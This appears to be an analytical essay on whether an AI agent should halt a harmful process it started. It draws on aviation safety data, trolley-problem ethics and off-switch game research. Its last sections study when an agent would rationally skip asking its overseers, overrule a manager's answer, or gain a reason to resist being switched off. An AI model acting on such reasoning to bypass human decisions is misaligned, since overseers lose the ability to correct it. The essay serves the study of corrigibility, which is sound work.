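*Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a safety notice from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, reports that continuing an unstable approach to landing makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. Most of these events are hard landings, landings too far down the runway, or tail strikes.

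A go-around carries risks too. Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* that, by flight crews' accounts, one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome. They conclude that a crew should go around only when continuing is riskier, which is the same rule as comparing S with qpH. They also found that pilots consider the official criteria unrealistic, and that some existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk.

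The 3 percent figure therefore does not show that the other 97 percent of crews chose the more dangerous option. An event can become 100 times more likely and still be rare. The figure does show that people rarely follow a written rule when they can usually get away with breaking it. The UK CAA warns that crews and airlines can misread an uneventful landing as proof that the margin was acceptable. An AI agent that learned only from the outcomes of its past decisions could make the same mistake.

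The regulator treats a go-around as the normal response to an unstable approach and requires a reason for continuing. A captain may still land, but should be able to name a specific hazard that makes going around more dangerous. Lack of confidence in the manoeuvre and pressure to keep to schedule do not count as reasons. Blajev and Curtis suggest that automatic alerts could be the most effective improvement.

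Both measures assume that somebody can stop the process. Perez used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible, either the legal authority to order it or the technical means to carry it out was missing, and a better decision rule would not supply either of them.

### Harms on different scales

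The rule works only if H and S are in the same unit, as they have been so far. Suppose instead that the vent would kill one worker, while the release would still injure 20 people. At a probability of 0.7, opening the vent prevents 11.2 injuries on average. Opening it is better only if one death is less bad than 11.2 such injuries, which arithmetic cannot determine.

Sunstein argues that some environmental losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from other losses. Converting them into money or injuries therefore hides part of what people care about, though this difference doesn't make them infinitely bad or determine what anyone should do. An agent comparing such a loss with another harm would do better to report the two separately and state the exchange rate its recommendation depends on. Some philosophers also deny that harms to different people add up, which affects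 what the agent may do.

### Small chances of catastrophe

Suppose the only danger at the plant is a small chance that a gas cloud reaches a town and injures 10,000 people. Opening the vent still injures 4 workers and works eight times in ten, so it is the better choice if the chance is above 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 1,000 it prevents 8 injuries on average, and at 1 in 10,000 it prevents 0.8. The decision therefore depends on telling those two probabilities apart, which few people or machines could do reliably.

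One response is to take extra precautions against the worst case. Sunstein accepted in an earlier article that paying to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense, like buying insurance. But he objected to a general rule of precaution because every option carries risks, so the rule would forbid every step, "including no step at all". The vent might also have a small chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by igniting the gas. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, with the same 10,000 people in danger, it would add 10 expected injuries to the harm of stopping. An agent that gives extra weight to disasters has to do so for both options, even though stopping looks like the cautious choice.

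### Errors in the agent's estimates

At the plant, opening the vent when no release was coming injures 4 people, while leaving it shut when a release was certain adds 12 expected injuries (20 instead of 8). The threshold of 0.25 already accounts for this difference, so the agent should not lower it further because the second mistake is worse.

Small errors in p do little damage. If an agent estimates p at 0.2 when it is really 0.3, it will let the process run on instead of opening the vent at once, which adds only 0.8 expected injuries. If p is really 0.7, the same choice adds 7.2. Leaving a harm out of S can be worse. At p = 0.7, the vent's harm would have to rise from 4 to more than 11.2 to change the decision. That margin is based on the known harms, so it offers no protection against a harm like the one everyone overlooked at Lac-Mégantic, which was far greater than anything they had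 considered.

Pilots' mistakes give some idea of when estimates go wrong. Van Es found that 82 percent of the late rejected takeoffs after 1993 had causes other than the engines. Crews have instruments and a clear rule for an engine failure, but little guidance on whether the aircraft can still fly after a strange noise or vibration. On one takeoff from Frankfurt, a captain heard a loud bang, felt severe vibration and concluded that the aircraft was unsafe. He managed to stop on the runway. The cause was a burst tyre, and he said later that he had never experienced such vibration. An agent whose process has gone wrong in an unfamiliar way is in a similar position, so its estimate of p deserves less trust than its estimates for failures its designers had studied.

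### Effort already spent

A sunk cost can't be recovered whatever happens next, so it is the same under every option and should not affect the decision. If the plant agent has spent six hours and $2 million worth of chemicals on the reaction, the comparison should leave out both figures but include the future value of the product. If continuing without a release would yield a batch worth $3 million, stopping loses that $3 million regardless of what the chemicals cost, and the loss is part of S.

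People find this hard to apply. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, reviews the tendency to stick with a task after priorities have changed, and links it to crews continuing unstable approaches. A discussion published by the Flight Safety Foundation mentions pride and company pressure to "get the job done". Not all of these motives are sunk-cost reasoning, since a pilot may want to arrive on time, but they lead to the same mistake because being close to finishing makes continuing seem better than it is.

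Harm that the stop has already done is also sunk, so it is no reason for continuing the stop or abandoning it. Suppose the vent jams half open after injuring the 4 workers, and the chance of a release is still 0.7. Forcing the vent would injure one more person and has an even chance of working. The agent should force it, because the expected number of further injuries is 8 if it does and 14 if it leaves the vent as it is.

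## Whether having started the process changes what the agent may do

The expected-harm rule gives the same answer whoever started the process. At the plant, it would apply equally to the agent that mixed the chemicals and to a stranger who reached the valve first. Many people feel that the two cases differ, though they disagree about how. An agent that caused the danger may have a stronger duty to end it, even if doing so harms others. Or it may have done enough harm already and have less right than anyone else to injure 4 more people.

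Act consequentialists think the rightness of an act depends only on its outcome. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes them as believing that if more people surviving is the greater good, it is always right for anyone to bring that about. The agent's history then matters only indirectly, for example because whoever started the reaction knows what is in the vessel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, one version of consequentialism, called the "utilitarianism of rights", counts respect for rights among the goods to maximise. Under this version, the agent and the stranger should still act alike, because everyone's violations go into one total.

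The standard objection is a case called Transplant, in which a surgeon can save five dying patients by killing one healthy person and sharing out the organs. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (Nye 2014) cites a survey by John Mikhail in which 92 percent of a diverse group called this wrong. Philosophers who agree usually believe in a side constraint on harming people. Kamm explains that a side constraint takes priority over producing good results and is not just another factor to weigh against them. The disagreement is then about what the constraint forbids and whether starting the process loosens it.

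### Doing, allowing and intending

Most people who believe in such constraints accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, illustrates the doctrine by contrasting pushing a boulder onto somebody with failing to stop a boulder that is already rolling.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the one between moving and keeping still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of an actor who ruins a performance by not turning up, and so seems to do harm by inaction. A donor who phones a lawyer to cancel a payment, so that a child starves, seems to allow harm by acting. So an agent that leaves the vent shut can't claim it merely allowed the injuries just because it did nothing at the time.

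James Rachels attacked the doctrine in 1975 with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the doctrine is about how much justification an act needs, so two unjustified deaths can be equally bad even if killing needs a stronger justification than letting die. Quinn's version is the useful one for the plant, where the issue is whether sparing 14 people on average justifies injuring 4.

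The doctrine of double effect forbids intending a harm, even as a means to a greater good, but permits causing a harm that the agent only foresees if the good is large enough. It rules out the surgeon's plan because the surgeon needs the healthy patient's body. It allows the plant agent to open the vent because the agent gains nothing from the workers' injuries and would prefer that they had already gone home.

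Philippa Foot thought the doctrine of double effect allowed too much. Suppose a doctor can save five patients with a gas that will seep into the next room and kill someone who cannot be moved. The doctor doesn't intend that death, but using the gas still seems wrong. Kamm objects that the doctrine also forbids too much, because a bad intention doesn't always make an act wrong. A driver who diverts a tram from five people to one acts permissibly even if he does it because the one is his enemy.

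### From the tram driver to the bystander

In the tram case, which Foot introduced in 1967, the brakes have failed, five people are on the track ahead, and the driver can steer onto a side track where one person will die. Most people think the driver may steer. Foot argued that the driver will kill somebody either way and should kill fewer people. The surgeon, however, has to choose between killing one person and letting five die, and Foot held that the duty not to kill outweighs the duty to rescue.

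Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. The bystander did not start the tram, so doing nothing would only let the five die. Even so, 90 percent of Mikhail's subjects said that diverting the tram was permissible. If they are right, Foot's explanation is at best incomplete, because the bystander may kill one person instead of letting five die.

In 2008 Thomson changed her mind. She gave the bystander a third option, sending the tram down a track where it would kill the bystander. She argued that nobody has to make that sacrifice, but anyone who wants to do a good deed must bear the burden themselves and not force it on a stranger. Stealing someone's money to give to charity is wrong for the same reason. She thought this also settled the original case. The worker on the side track has not agreed to die and has no duty to, so a bystander who would not sacrifice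 their own life has no right to sacrifice the worker's.

Kamm replies that people may sometimes impose burdens on others that they would not volunteer to bear themselves. A government may draft soldiers who had no duty to enlist. Somebody with one life preserver to spare may throw it to five drowning people and let a sixth drown, even if they would not drown to save the five. William FitzPatrick argues that the theft comparison fails because stealing is wrong except in exceptional cases, and the tram is an exceptional case. Nye has some sympathy with Thomson's conclusion but thinks her argument is inconclusive, since a reader who believes the constraint doesn't cover diverting a tram will also reject the comparison with theft. That seems right, and the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who did not already doubt that the bystander may divert the tram.

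If Thomson's later view is correct, the agent that started the runaway reaction would have to open the vent, while a separate safety agent that came across it would have to leave the vent shut, even though the valve and the 4 workers are the same in both cases. Thomson also held that the driver, unlike the bystander, must turn the tram on himself if he can. At the plant, the equivalent would be stopping the reaction in a way that wrecks the agent's own servers. This is easier to demand of software than of a person, and an agent that can stop the reaction this way should do so rather than use a method that injures workers.

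### Kamm's harder cases

Kamm tests Foot's rule by giving the driver other ways to stop the tram. In one case, the driver can press a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge into the tram's path, and his body stops it. In another, the driver can set off a bomb that stops the tram, but a piece of the bomb kills a bystander. Either way the driver kills one person instead of five, which Foot's rule permits. Kamm thinks both acts are wrong, and uses the cases to argue that someone about to kill five people may not use just any method to kill fewer. Double effect could explain why toppling the man is wrong, since his body is what stops the tram, but it can't explain why setting off the bomb is wrong, since the bystander's death is a side effect.

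Next, the driver is thrown from the tram and lands beside a switch. He is no longer driving, so if he did nothing at that moment, he would be letting the five die. Kamm believes he may still divert the tram. The case is meant to show that someone who would only be letting people die at the time can still be permitted to kill.

In the last case, from Thomson, the five patients in Transplant are dying because their own doctor caused their organ failure. If they die, he will have killed them. He still may not cut up a healthy patient to save them, and Thomson concluded that he had no more right to do so than any other doctor.

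Kamm considers a small revision to Foot's rule. Killing stays forbidden when the alternative is only to let people die, but a person may kill "rather than become the killer of others". This gives the verdict Kamm wants for the thrown driver, who will have killed the five if the tram he started reaches them. But the guilty doctor and the driver who declines to topple the man will also become killers. The principle would allow each of them to kill one person, so it needs a limit on how the person may kill.

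Once that limit is added, the rest of the principle makes little difference. If a bystander may also divert the tram, and neither the bystander nor the driver may topple the man, then the method used determines what is allowed in both cases, and having started the tram adds no permission. Oddly, the principle also gives whoever created the danger wider permission to harm people, so a reckless agent could do things that a careful one may not.

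On Kamm's account, starting the tram can create a duty to divert it. A bystander is permitted to divert the tram, but the driver might be required to, and might have to accept a heavy personal cost to avoid killing the five. Kamm doubts that the driver always has this duty. If the tram ran away mainly because of things beyond the driver's control, it is not clear that a driver who could not bring himself to kill someone deliberately has treated the five unjustly.

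### Does an agent that lets its own process run kill, or let die?

Under Foot's rule, what the agent should do at the plant depends on the answer. If continuing the process would count as injuring the 20 people, the agent is choosing between injuring more people and injuring fewer, and should open the vent. If it would only count as letting them get hurt, the agent is in the surgeon's position and should leave the vent shut.

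Thomson wrote that a motorist whose brakes fail, and who takes his hands off the wheel and runs down five people, "cannot at all plausibly insist that he merely lets them die". Kamm is less sure about the driver of a tram. At the moment of choice, the driver may only be letting the tram continue, and he may become the killer of the five because he started it earlier and then let it go on.

A reasonable test is whether the agent is still contributing to the process. An agent that is still pumping chemicals into the vessel and heating them resembles the motorist, while one that finished mixing an hour ago and is now watching the pressure rise is closer to the thrown driver. Many real processes combine the two. The agent can often end its own contribution without hurting anyone, for instance by closing the feed valve, and it should do that before anyone debates whether to open the vent. The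 hard choice is about the part of the process that would continue without the agent.

Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have written about that part under the heading of letting oneself do harm. In the usual example, an agent poisoned a teapot this morning, and the victim will drink from it this afternoon unless the agent gives a warning. Failing to warn is not a second poisoning. It does, however, turn the first act into a killing. Unruh describes two variations that pull in different directions:

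- The agent has time either to warn the victim or to save two strangers from drowning. Most people think the agent must warn the victim, although for somebody who had poisoned nobody, saving two would be better than saving one.
- Two victims are about to drink, and the agent can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger trapped on the road. Most people think the agent must not do this, even though it would then have killed one person instead of two.

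The first judgement suggests that letting oneself do harm is worse than ordinary cases of allowing harm, and the second suggests that it is less bad than doing harm. Persson doubted that anyone could justify both. He found it mysterious that what a person does now should matter so much more than what the same person did this morning. He also saw "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of rights than about everybody else's.

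Unruh tentatively suggests that people have special obligations to those they have put at risk. These obligations are strong enough to require an agent to help its own victims before strangers, but too weak to let it kill an innocent person on their behalf. They apply even to people who aren't to blame, so a person who put arsenic in the tea because someone else had labelled the jar as sugar should still hurry back with a warning. This account suits AI agents well because it doesn't depend on whether software can be blamed.

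On this view, the agent at the plant would deal with its own reaction before helping at a larger accident that somebody else caused, but it would get no special permission to injure the workers. Unruh points out a problem with the view, using a version of the case in which the agent isn't sure whether the white powder was arsenic or sugar. Intuitively, the agent may go back and pour the tea away even if it is only 75 percent sure that the powder was arsenic, and leave five strangers to die who have certainly swallowed arsenic. It is hard to see why a merely probable victim of the agent's own action should count for that much.

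The special obligation also depends on the agent being the same over time. Unruh says that whoever lets the harm happen must be identifiable as whoever set it going. A city council that bought faulty railway switchboards and later declines to replace them lets itself do harm, while a pressure group that could have lobbied the council only allows it. If the plant's owners replaced the agent with a newer model halfway through the reaction, the new model would presumably lack the special obligation, as the pressure group does. The company would still have it, because it would be the same company throughout.

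In one of Hanna's cases, an agent that created a threat to five people has pressed a button that will save them but kill somebody else. It then has second thoughts, and can press a second button to cancel the first. Hanna thinks anyone who considers the first press wrong would presumably have to say that the agent must now undo it. Unruh replies that the five are no longer in danger, and that pressing the second button would endanger them again. The equivalent at the plant is an agent that opens the vent and then wonders whether to close it before the gas reaches the workers. According to Unruh, the doctrine of doing and allowing supports neither answer, because the agent would be letting itself do harm either way. The doctrine also doesn't settle whether the agent should disable the second button beforehand, which is roughly what a fixed commit point does.

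### Breaking a constraint to prevent more breaches of one's own

If opening the vent does break a constraint, perhaps the agent may break it once to avoid breaking it several times. Philosophers have argued for decades about a related puzzle, the paradox of deontology. In *The Paradox of Deontology*, Bruns (2021) imagines that you could murder a rich uncle and give his money to charity. If you don't, your friend James will murder two uncles for the same total sum. Most people think the first murder is still wrong, even though it would mean fewer murders. Bruns splits the puzzle in two. It seems irrational to object to murder yet refuse to reduce the number of murders. It also seems morally inappropriate to care about anything else when more people are about to suffer the same harm.

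A common answer is that each person is morally responsible for their own conduct first. This explains why nobody should commit one murder to prevent someone else from committing two. It doesn't explain why an agent shouldn't breach a constraint once to prevent more breaches of its own. Johnson (2019) addresses this problem in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* and denies that people may break a constraint to reduce their own total number of breaches. In Johnson's view, a constraint applies to a particular agent at a particular time, so the agent should not do the forbidden thing now, whatever it has done before or will do later.

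Côté (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, defends the opposite conclusion, that one has a duty to violate a few rights if that is the only way to stop oneself from later violating more rights that are at least as stringent. Côté derives this duty from widely accepted requirements of consistency between choices at different times. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, instead defends constraints by appealing to the agent's relationship to the people it would harm. Bruns bases constraints on people's moral standing, which Bruns ranks above what happens to them, rather than on anything about the agent.

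Côté's argument fits the plant case less well than it first appears to. It covers violations that the agent has yet to commit, and the plant agent has already started the reaction. If letting the reaction run counts as a new violation, Côté's duty requires the agent to open the vent. If starting the reaction was the only violation, no violation remains to be prevented, only its effects. And if the agent started the reaction with proper care and was unlucky, it may not have violated anyone's rights yet. So even a reader who accepts Côté's argument first has to decide whether letting the reaction run violates anyone's rights.

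### Leaving a wrongful course slowly

In a 1989 essay on nuclear deterrence, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady described "extrication", a third option besides stopping at once and continuing to the end. A government may conclude that threatening to use nuclear weapons is wrong, but fear that giving them up overnight would make a war more likely. Coady thought that people in such a position may have to continue with the wrong for a while to get out of it with less harm.

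Taking down the half-finished building described by Soares and colleagues, instead of stopping at once, would be an exit of this kind. At the plant, extrication might mean holding the reaction steady for ten minutes while the workers near the vent get away. The ten minutes are justified because they are part of stopping. The same argument doesn't justify finishing the batch, and an agent that relies on it should be able to say when it will be out. The argument is also open to abuse, because anyone who wants to continue a process can call it a gradual exit. It doesn't apply when each minute of delay makes the process more dangerous.

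### How the stop does its harm

Kamm's cases suggest that the method of stopping matters more than who started the process. Three versions of the plant's stop make the difference visible. In each, the reaction ends and 4 workers suffer the same injuries:

- **Redirected threat.** The vent carries the vessel's own hot gas away from the 20 people and over the 4 workers.
- **Side effect.** The agent pours in a chemical that kills the reaction and gives off fumes, which injure the workers.
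- **People as means.** The plant shuts down automatically when workers' personal alarms detect that they are badly hurt. The agent has no other way to set off the alarms, so it injures the workers.

Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm is, roughly, that it is permissible to harm people by removing a threat, but not to harm them directly with a separate device used to remove it. The tram's turning away makes the five safe, and the same movement kills the one. The bomb, by contrast, is only a cause of the tram's stopping, and it kills the bystander directly. Kamm suggests that in the first kind of case one person takes another's place in facing a danger, while in the second a person's life comes second to the usefulness of a bomb or a body. The principle permits the vent but not the fumes or the alarms.

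The principle can favour stopping the process in a way that harms more people. Kamm imagines a driver who can let the tram kill five, divert it so that it knocks two people off a bridge, or topple one man to block it. The driver may be permitted to kill the two but not the one.

Kamm acknowledges problems with the principle. Suppose a tractor is also heading toward the five, and the tram, if diverted, will hit a switch that stops the tractor. Diverting the tram seems permissible, but the principle as first stated does not allow it, because turning the tram away does not by itself make the five safe. Kamm also thinks people may use a gas that is harmless in itself but stirs up air currents that carry deadly germs to somebody, but may not use a gas that is poisonous. An engineer choosing between two ways of stopping a process that cause identical injuries would have trouble seeing why this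 distinction should decide the choice.

Stopping an agent can harm people by taking away something they need, such as the electricity it was supplying to a clinic. Jeff McMahan argued that withdrawing protection counts as merely allowing harm only if the agent itself provided the protection, and if the protection either needed the agent's continuing effort or had not yet begun to work. On this view, an agent that stops generating the clinic's power allows harm, but one that cuts the clinic off from somebody else's supply does harm. Other things being equal, a designer has a reason to prefer a stop that ends a service the agent provides over one that releases gas.

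According to Kamm, even when harming someone is permissible, that person doesn't have to accept the harm. The man on the side track may send the tram back if he can. So the agent might be right to open the vent, and the four workers might be equally entitled to jam it shut. A rule requiring the agent to treat them as saboteurs would be a mistake.

### Are these distinctions real?

Nye argues that harming somebody as a side effect is no better than harming them as a means. Nye turns the tram case into Transplant through eleven small changes, each supposed to be as obviously irrelevant as the colour of the victim's skin. If none of the changes makes a moral difference, the two cases are morally equivalent. Nye also cites Foot's case of a rescuer who could reach five drowning people only by driving over someone on the way. That death would be a side effect, but it seems about as bad as taking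 the organs in Transplant.

Either there is then no constraint on harming people, and even the transplant would be acceptable if its benefits were certain, or the constraint is real and covers side effects too, so diverting the tram is wrong. Nye leans towards the second view but doesn't claim to settle the question. Extending the constraint to side effects would have large consequences, since modern war seems bound to kill civilians as a side effect, and McMahan has suggested that such a constraint amounts to pacifism in practice.

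Defenders of the distinctions can cite Kamm's argument that the same feature may matter in one setting and not in another. If so, testing a feature in one setting can't show that it never matters. This point has limited force against Nye's argument, which connects two cases by a chain of steps. If no step makes a difference where it occurs, the cases at the two ends are equivalent, so a defender has to identify a step that does matter. Under Kamm's principle, that could be the step at which a separate device starts doing the harm. Nye finds principles of this kind deeply implausible, and the dispute depends on whether to trust judgements about whole cases or about the steps between them.

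Kamm has a better reply to those who would drop constraints entirely. In her version of the tram case, there are five people on each track. The bystander clearly should leave the switch alone, but if killing were no worse than letting die, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander diverted the tram. So the difference between killing and letting die still matters, even if it can be outweighed when diverting the tram would kill one person and save five.

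The main positions give these verdicts on the three versions of the stop:

| Position | Vent redirects the gas | Chemical gives off fumes | Injuries set off the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Double effect | Stop | Stop | Don't stop |
| Foot's rule, if running on is injuring people | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Foot's rule, if running on is letting them be injured | Don't stop | Don't stop | Don't stop |
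| Kamm's principle | Stop | Don't stop | Don't stop |
| Nye, if there are no constraints | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Nye, if constraints cover side effects | Don't stop* | Don't stop* | Don't stop* |

*Unless running on would also break the constraint.

Whether the agent started the process changes the verdict only under Foot's rule and possibly under Nye's extended constraint. Under double effect and Kamm's principle, the verdict depends on how the agent stops it. The vent that redirects gas has the widest support, and the alarms have the least. Even the consequentialist might hesitate over the alarms after considering what it would be like to work beside a machine that had once hurt people to trip a sensor.

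The table also makes the plant look more like a trolley case than it is. Philosophers stipulate that the five will certainly die, whereas at the plant the 4 injuries are certain and the release has a probability of 0.7. Nye notes that the side effects people normally accept are often much less likely than the benefits that justify them, as when a driver with well-checked brakes risks hitting somebody. With the vent, the side effects are more likely than the benefit. Someone who believes in constraints could reasonably require the release to be more likely, or to endanger more than 20 people, before agreeing to open the vent.

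### Whether people hold machines to the same norms

These theories rely heavily on people's intuitions about what is right, which have known weaknesses. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 72 percent of people chose a treatment plan that would save 200 out of 600 patients for certain over a gamble. When the researchers described the same plan as one in which 400 would die, 22 percent chose it. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral opinion of an act affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. Someone who already blames the plant agent may therefore be more inclined to say that it injured the 20, in which case the classification would not independently support the blame.

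People may also judge a machine differently from a person. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues reported two online experiments about a runaway train in a mine, in which either a human or a robot could divert the train from several miners toward one. Participants more strongly expected the robot to divert the train, and they blamed it more than the human for not doing so. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2018 that people generally dislike having machines make moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war. These findings are compatible, because someone may want a machine to divert the train if it has to choose and still prefer that a person make the choice.

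Philosophers disagree more about which of the usual reasons for constraints would apply to machines than about whether constraints could apply to them at all. Kamm pointed out in 2020 that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can, so reasons that concern the victim apply to both. Reasons that depend on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine that has no experiences. That would weaken the part of Unruh's defence of special concern for one's own victims that rests on a human's sense of responsibility, but not the part that rests on what the agent owes to people it has endangered. Fiona Woollard has argued that unsettled conventions partly determine how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to a machine's designers and users.

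Malle's robot had not set the train moving, so the experiments leave open whether people would expect more of a machine that had.

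## Deciding who makes the choice, the agent or the people in charge

Suppose the plant agent has concluded that opening the vent is better than letting the process continue, and that it is permissible to injure the 4 workers to prevent a likely release. It could still ask the plant's manager what to do instead of acting on its own conclusion. Asking helps if the manager knows something the agent doesn't, but does harm if the manager gives the wrong answer or takes too long.

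### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice with a simple model of a robot and a person. The robot has an action in mind. It aims only at what is good for the person, but it isn't sure whether the action is good. Call the action's value to the person U, which is negative if the action is bad. The robot moves first and has three choices:

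- act at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait for an answer.

If the robot waits, the person either lets it act, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0. A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. The robot can't do better by acting at once or by switching itself off, and it expects to do worse if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. In symbols, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0). This is the inequality behind option value, and here the information that arrives later is the person's decision.

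*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking her is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

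The argument holds only if the person's answers depend on whether the action is good. If lightning were equally likely to hit the off-switch whatever the robot proposed, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off and would have a reason to protect itself. The robot must also be unsure how good the action is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking, and if it thinks the person might make a mistake, it does better by going ahead.

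Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so showing the child an off-switch would be irresponsible. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. It would ask more often but be less useful, because it would be worse at choosing what to propose.

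### What a harmful stop changes

In the original game, switching off is harmless and always has a value of 0. At the plant, stopping means opening the vent, which injures 4 people. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) allow for such harm in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* by letting the value of switching off vary with the circumstances.

The harm done by stopping is not in itself a reason for the agent to keep the decision, because the argument for deference depends only on the difference in harm between the two options. Continuing causes 4 fewer injuries than venting if no release is coming, and 16 more if one is. A person who knows whether a release is coming will choose correctly, and the agent can't improve on that choice.

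Suppose the vent always works and the chance of a release is 0.7. Acting alone, the agent opens the vent and injures 4 people. A person who knows whether the release is coming opens the vent only when necessary, so the expected number of injuries is 0.7 × 4, or 2.8.

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not a release is coming. A wrong answer before a release leads to 20 injuries instead of 4, which adds 0.7 × 16e, or 11.2e, to the expected number of injuries. A wrong answer when no release is coming injures 4 people needlessly, which adds 0.3 × 4e, or 1.2e. The expected total is 2.8 + 12.4e.

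| Who decides | Expected injuries |
|---|---|
| Agent alone, opening the vent | 4.0 |
| Fully informed person | 2.8 |
| Person who is wrong 5% of the time | 3.4 |
| Person who is wrong 10% of the time | 4.04 |
| Person who is wrong 20% of the time | 5.3 |

In the invented plant, the agent does better by deferring than by acting alone only if the person is wrong less than about 10 percent of the time. This limit comes from applying the game to the plant and does not appear in any of the papers on the game.

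The rate of human error the agent can tolerate also depends on how sure the agent is. If the agent puts the chance of a release at 0.5, it can tolerate a person who is wrong 20 percent of the time. The limit falls to about 2.7 percent at 0.9 and 0.25 percent at 0.99. Neth finds the same pattern with the hotel. If the assistant is 90 percent sure that Alice will like it, asking stops being worthwhile once her answers mislead more than about 1.2 percent of the time. For any error rate above zero, a confident enough agent would do better not to ask.

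### Which mistakes matter

Nine-tenths of the harm from human error at the plant comes from leaving the vent shut before a release. It is always worth asking a person whose only errors are opening the vent needlessly, because even opening it every time would do no more harm than the agent's own policy.

People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who has trouble telling similar options apart but recognises large differences. Suppose the plant's manager is like this and misses a coming release 2.3 percent of the time, but opens the vent needlessly 31 percent of the time when none is coming. The manager is then wrong in about 11 percent of all cases, which is over the limit. Deferring still leads to 3.4 expected injuries, fewer than the agent's 4, because most of the mistakes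 are needless vent openings, which injure fewer people than missed releases.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a rule for when an agent should wait for an erratic person's decision. Let μ be the action's expected value, σ the standard deviation of the agent's estimate, and β a measure of how erratic the person is. If the estimate follows a bell curve, the agent should wait as long as μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ = 10 and β = 5, it should wait if μ is between −10 and 10. If the person is twice as erratic, the range is −5 to 5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and finds that the agent's choice depends on five statistics.

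The calculation so far assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, which is generous. If it wrongly leaves the vent shut one time in ten, acting alone leads to 5 expected injuries, and deferring is better as long as the person is wrong less than about 18 percent of the time. The person's mistakes should therefore be compared with the agent's.

### Asking and then deciding anyway

An agent might ask the manager and then do what it thinks best. Suppose the manager, who is wrong 15 percent of the time, says to leave the vent shut. The agent's estimate of the chance of a release falls from 0.7 to about 0.29. If the vent always works, opening it is better whenever that chance is above 0.2, so the agent opens it. The agent would also have opened it if the manager had said to, so the manager's answer could not have changed what the agent did.

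Neth uses this difference to separate learning from deference. Under fairly standard assumptions, an agent never expects more information to make it do worse, because it can ignore what it hears. An agent that defers can't ignore the person's decision, so it may expect to do worse by deferring if it thinks the person will be wrong.

An agent that overrules a manager who really is mistaken does less harm than one that defers. Neth accepts this if the agent's starting beliefs are reasonable, but points out that the game was supposed to make people safe without requiring designers to get such things exactly right. An agent with strange starting beliefs could be just as confident. In Neth's example, an agent carries out a plan against climate change without asking and turns the sky permanently orange.

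Another doubt is whether real agents would value information at all. The usual proof that they would assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that agents with a special aversion to bad outcomes can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead them, and that exact updating is computationally intractable. These are reasons not to treat the game as a guarantee, but they are less useful for predicting what a particular agent at a particular plant would do.

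### Delay and silence

The original game also assumes that the agent loses nothing by asking. The post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes this assumption and two others: that the game is played only once and that the person is rational. Small changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that no longer defers to the person.

Suppose the vent at the plant still always works, but injures an average of 0.2 more workers for each minute the agent waits for the manager's answer. The agent should then wait for a fully informed manager if the answer will come within about eight and a half minutes. If the manager is wrong 5 percent of the time, that limit falls to a little over four minutes.

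It matters what the agent does if nobody answers. Suppose the agent sets a deadline of three minutes and the manager, if reachable, is fully informed. If the agent opens the vent when the deadline passes, asking is worthwhile as long as the manager answers at least 44 percent of the time. If it leaves the vent shut, the manager has to answer at least 93 percent of the time. People who want an agent to ask first should therefore also tell it what to do if they don't reply, because otherwise it may let the harmful process continue whenever they can't be reached.

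Making an agent stop by default, unless people authorise it to continue, can also do harm. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), an article in Scientific American, reports a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, that each data-centre chip should run only as long as an authorised message arrives every minute. This would be a strong off-switch for a model that answers questions, but if an agent were cooling a reactor, a broken network connection could trigger a harmful stop that nobody had chosen.

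### Giving the decision to whoever knows more

The manager in these calculations knew whether the release was coming. In a real plant, the agent may know more about the reaction, since it can read every sensor at once, while the manager may know more about where the workers are.

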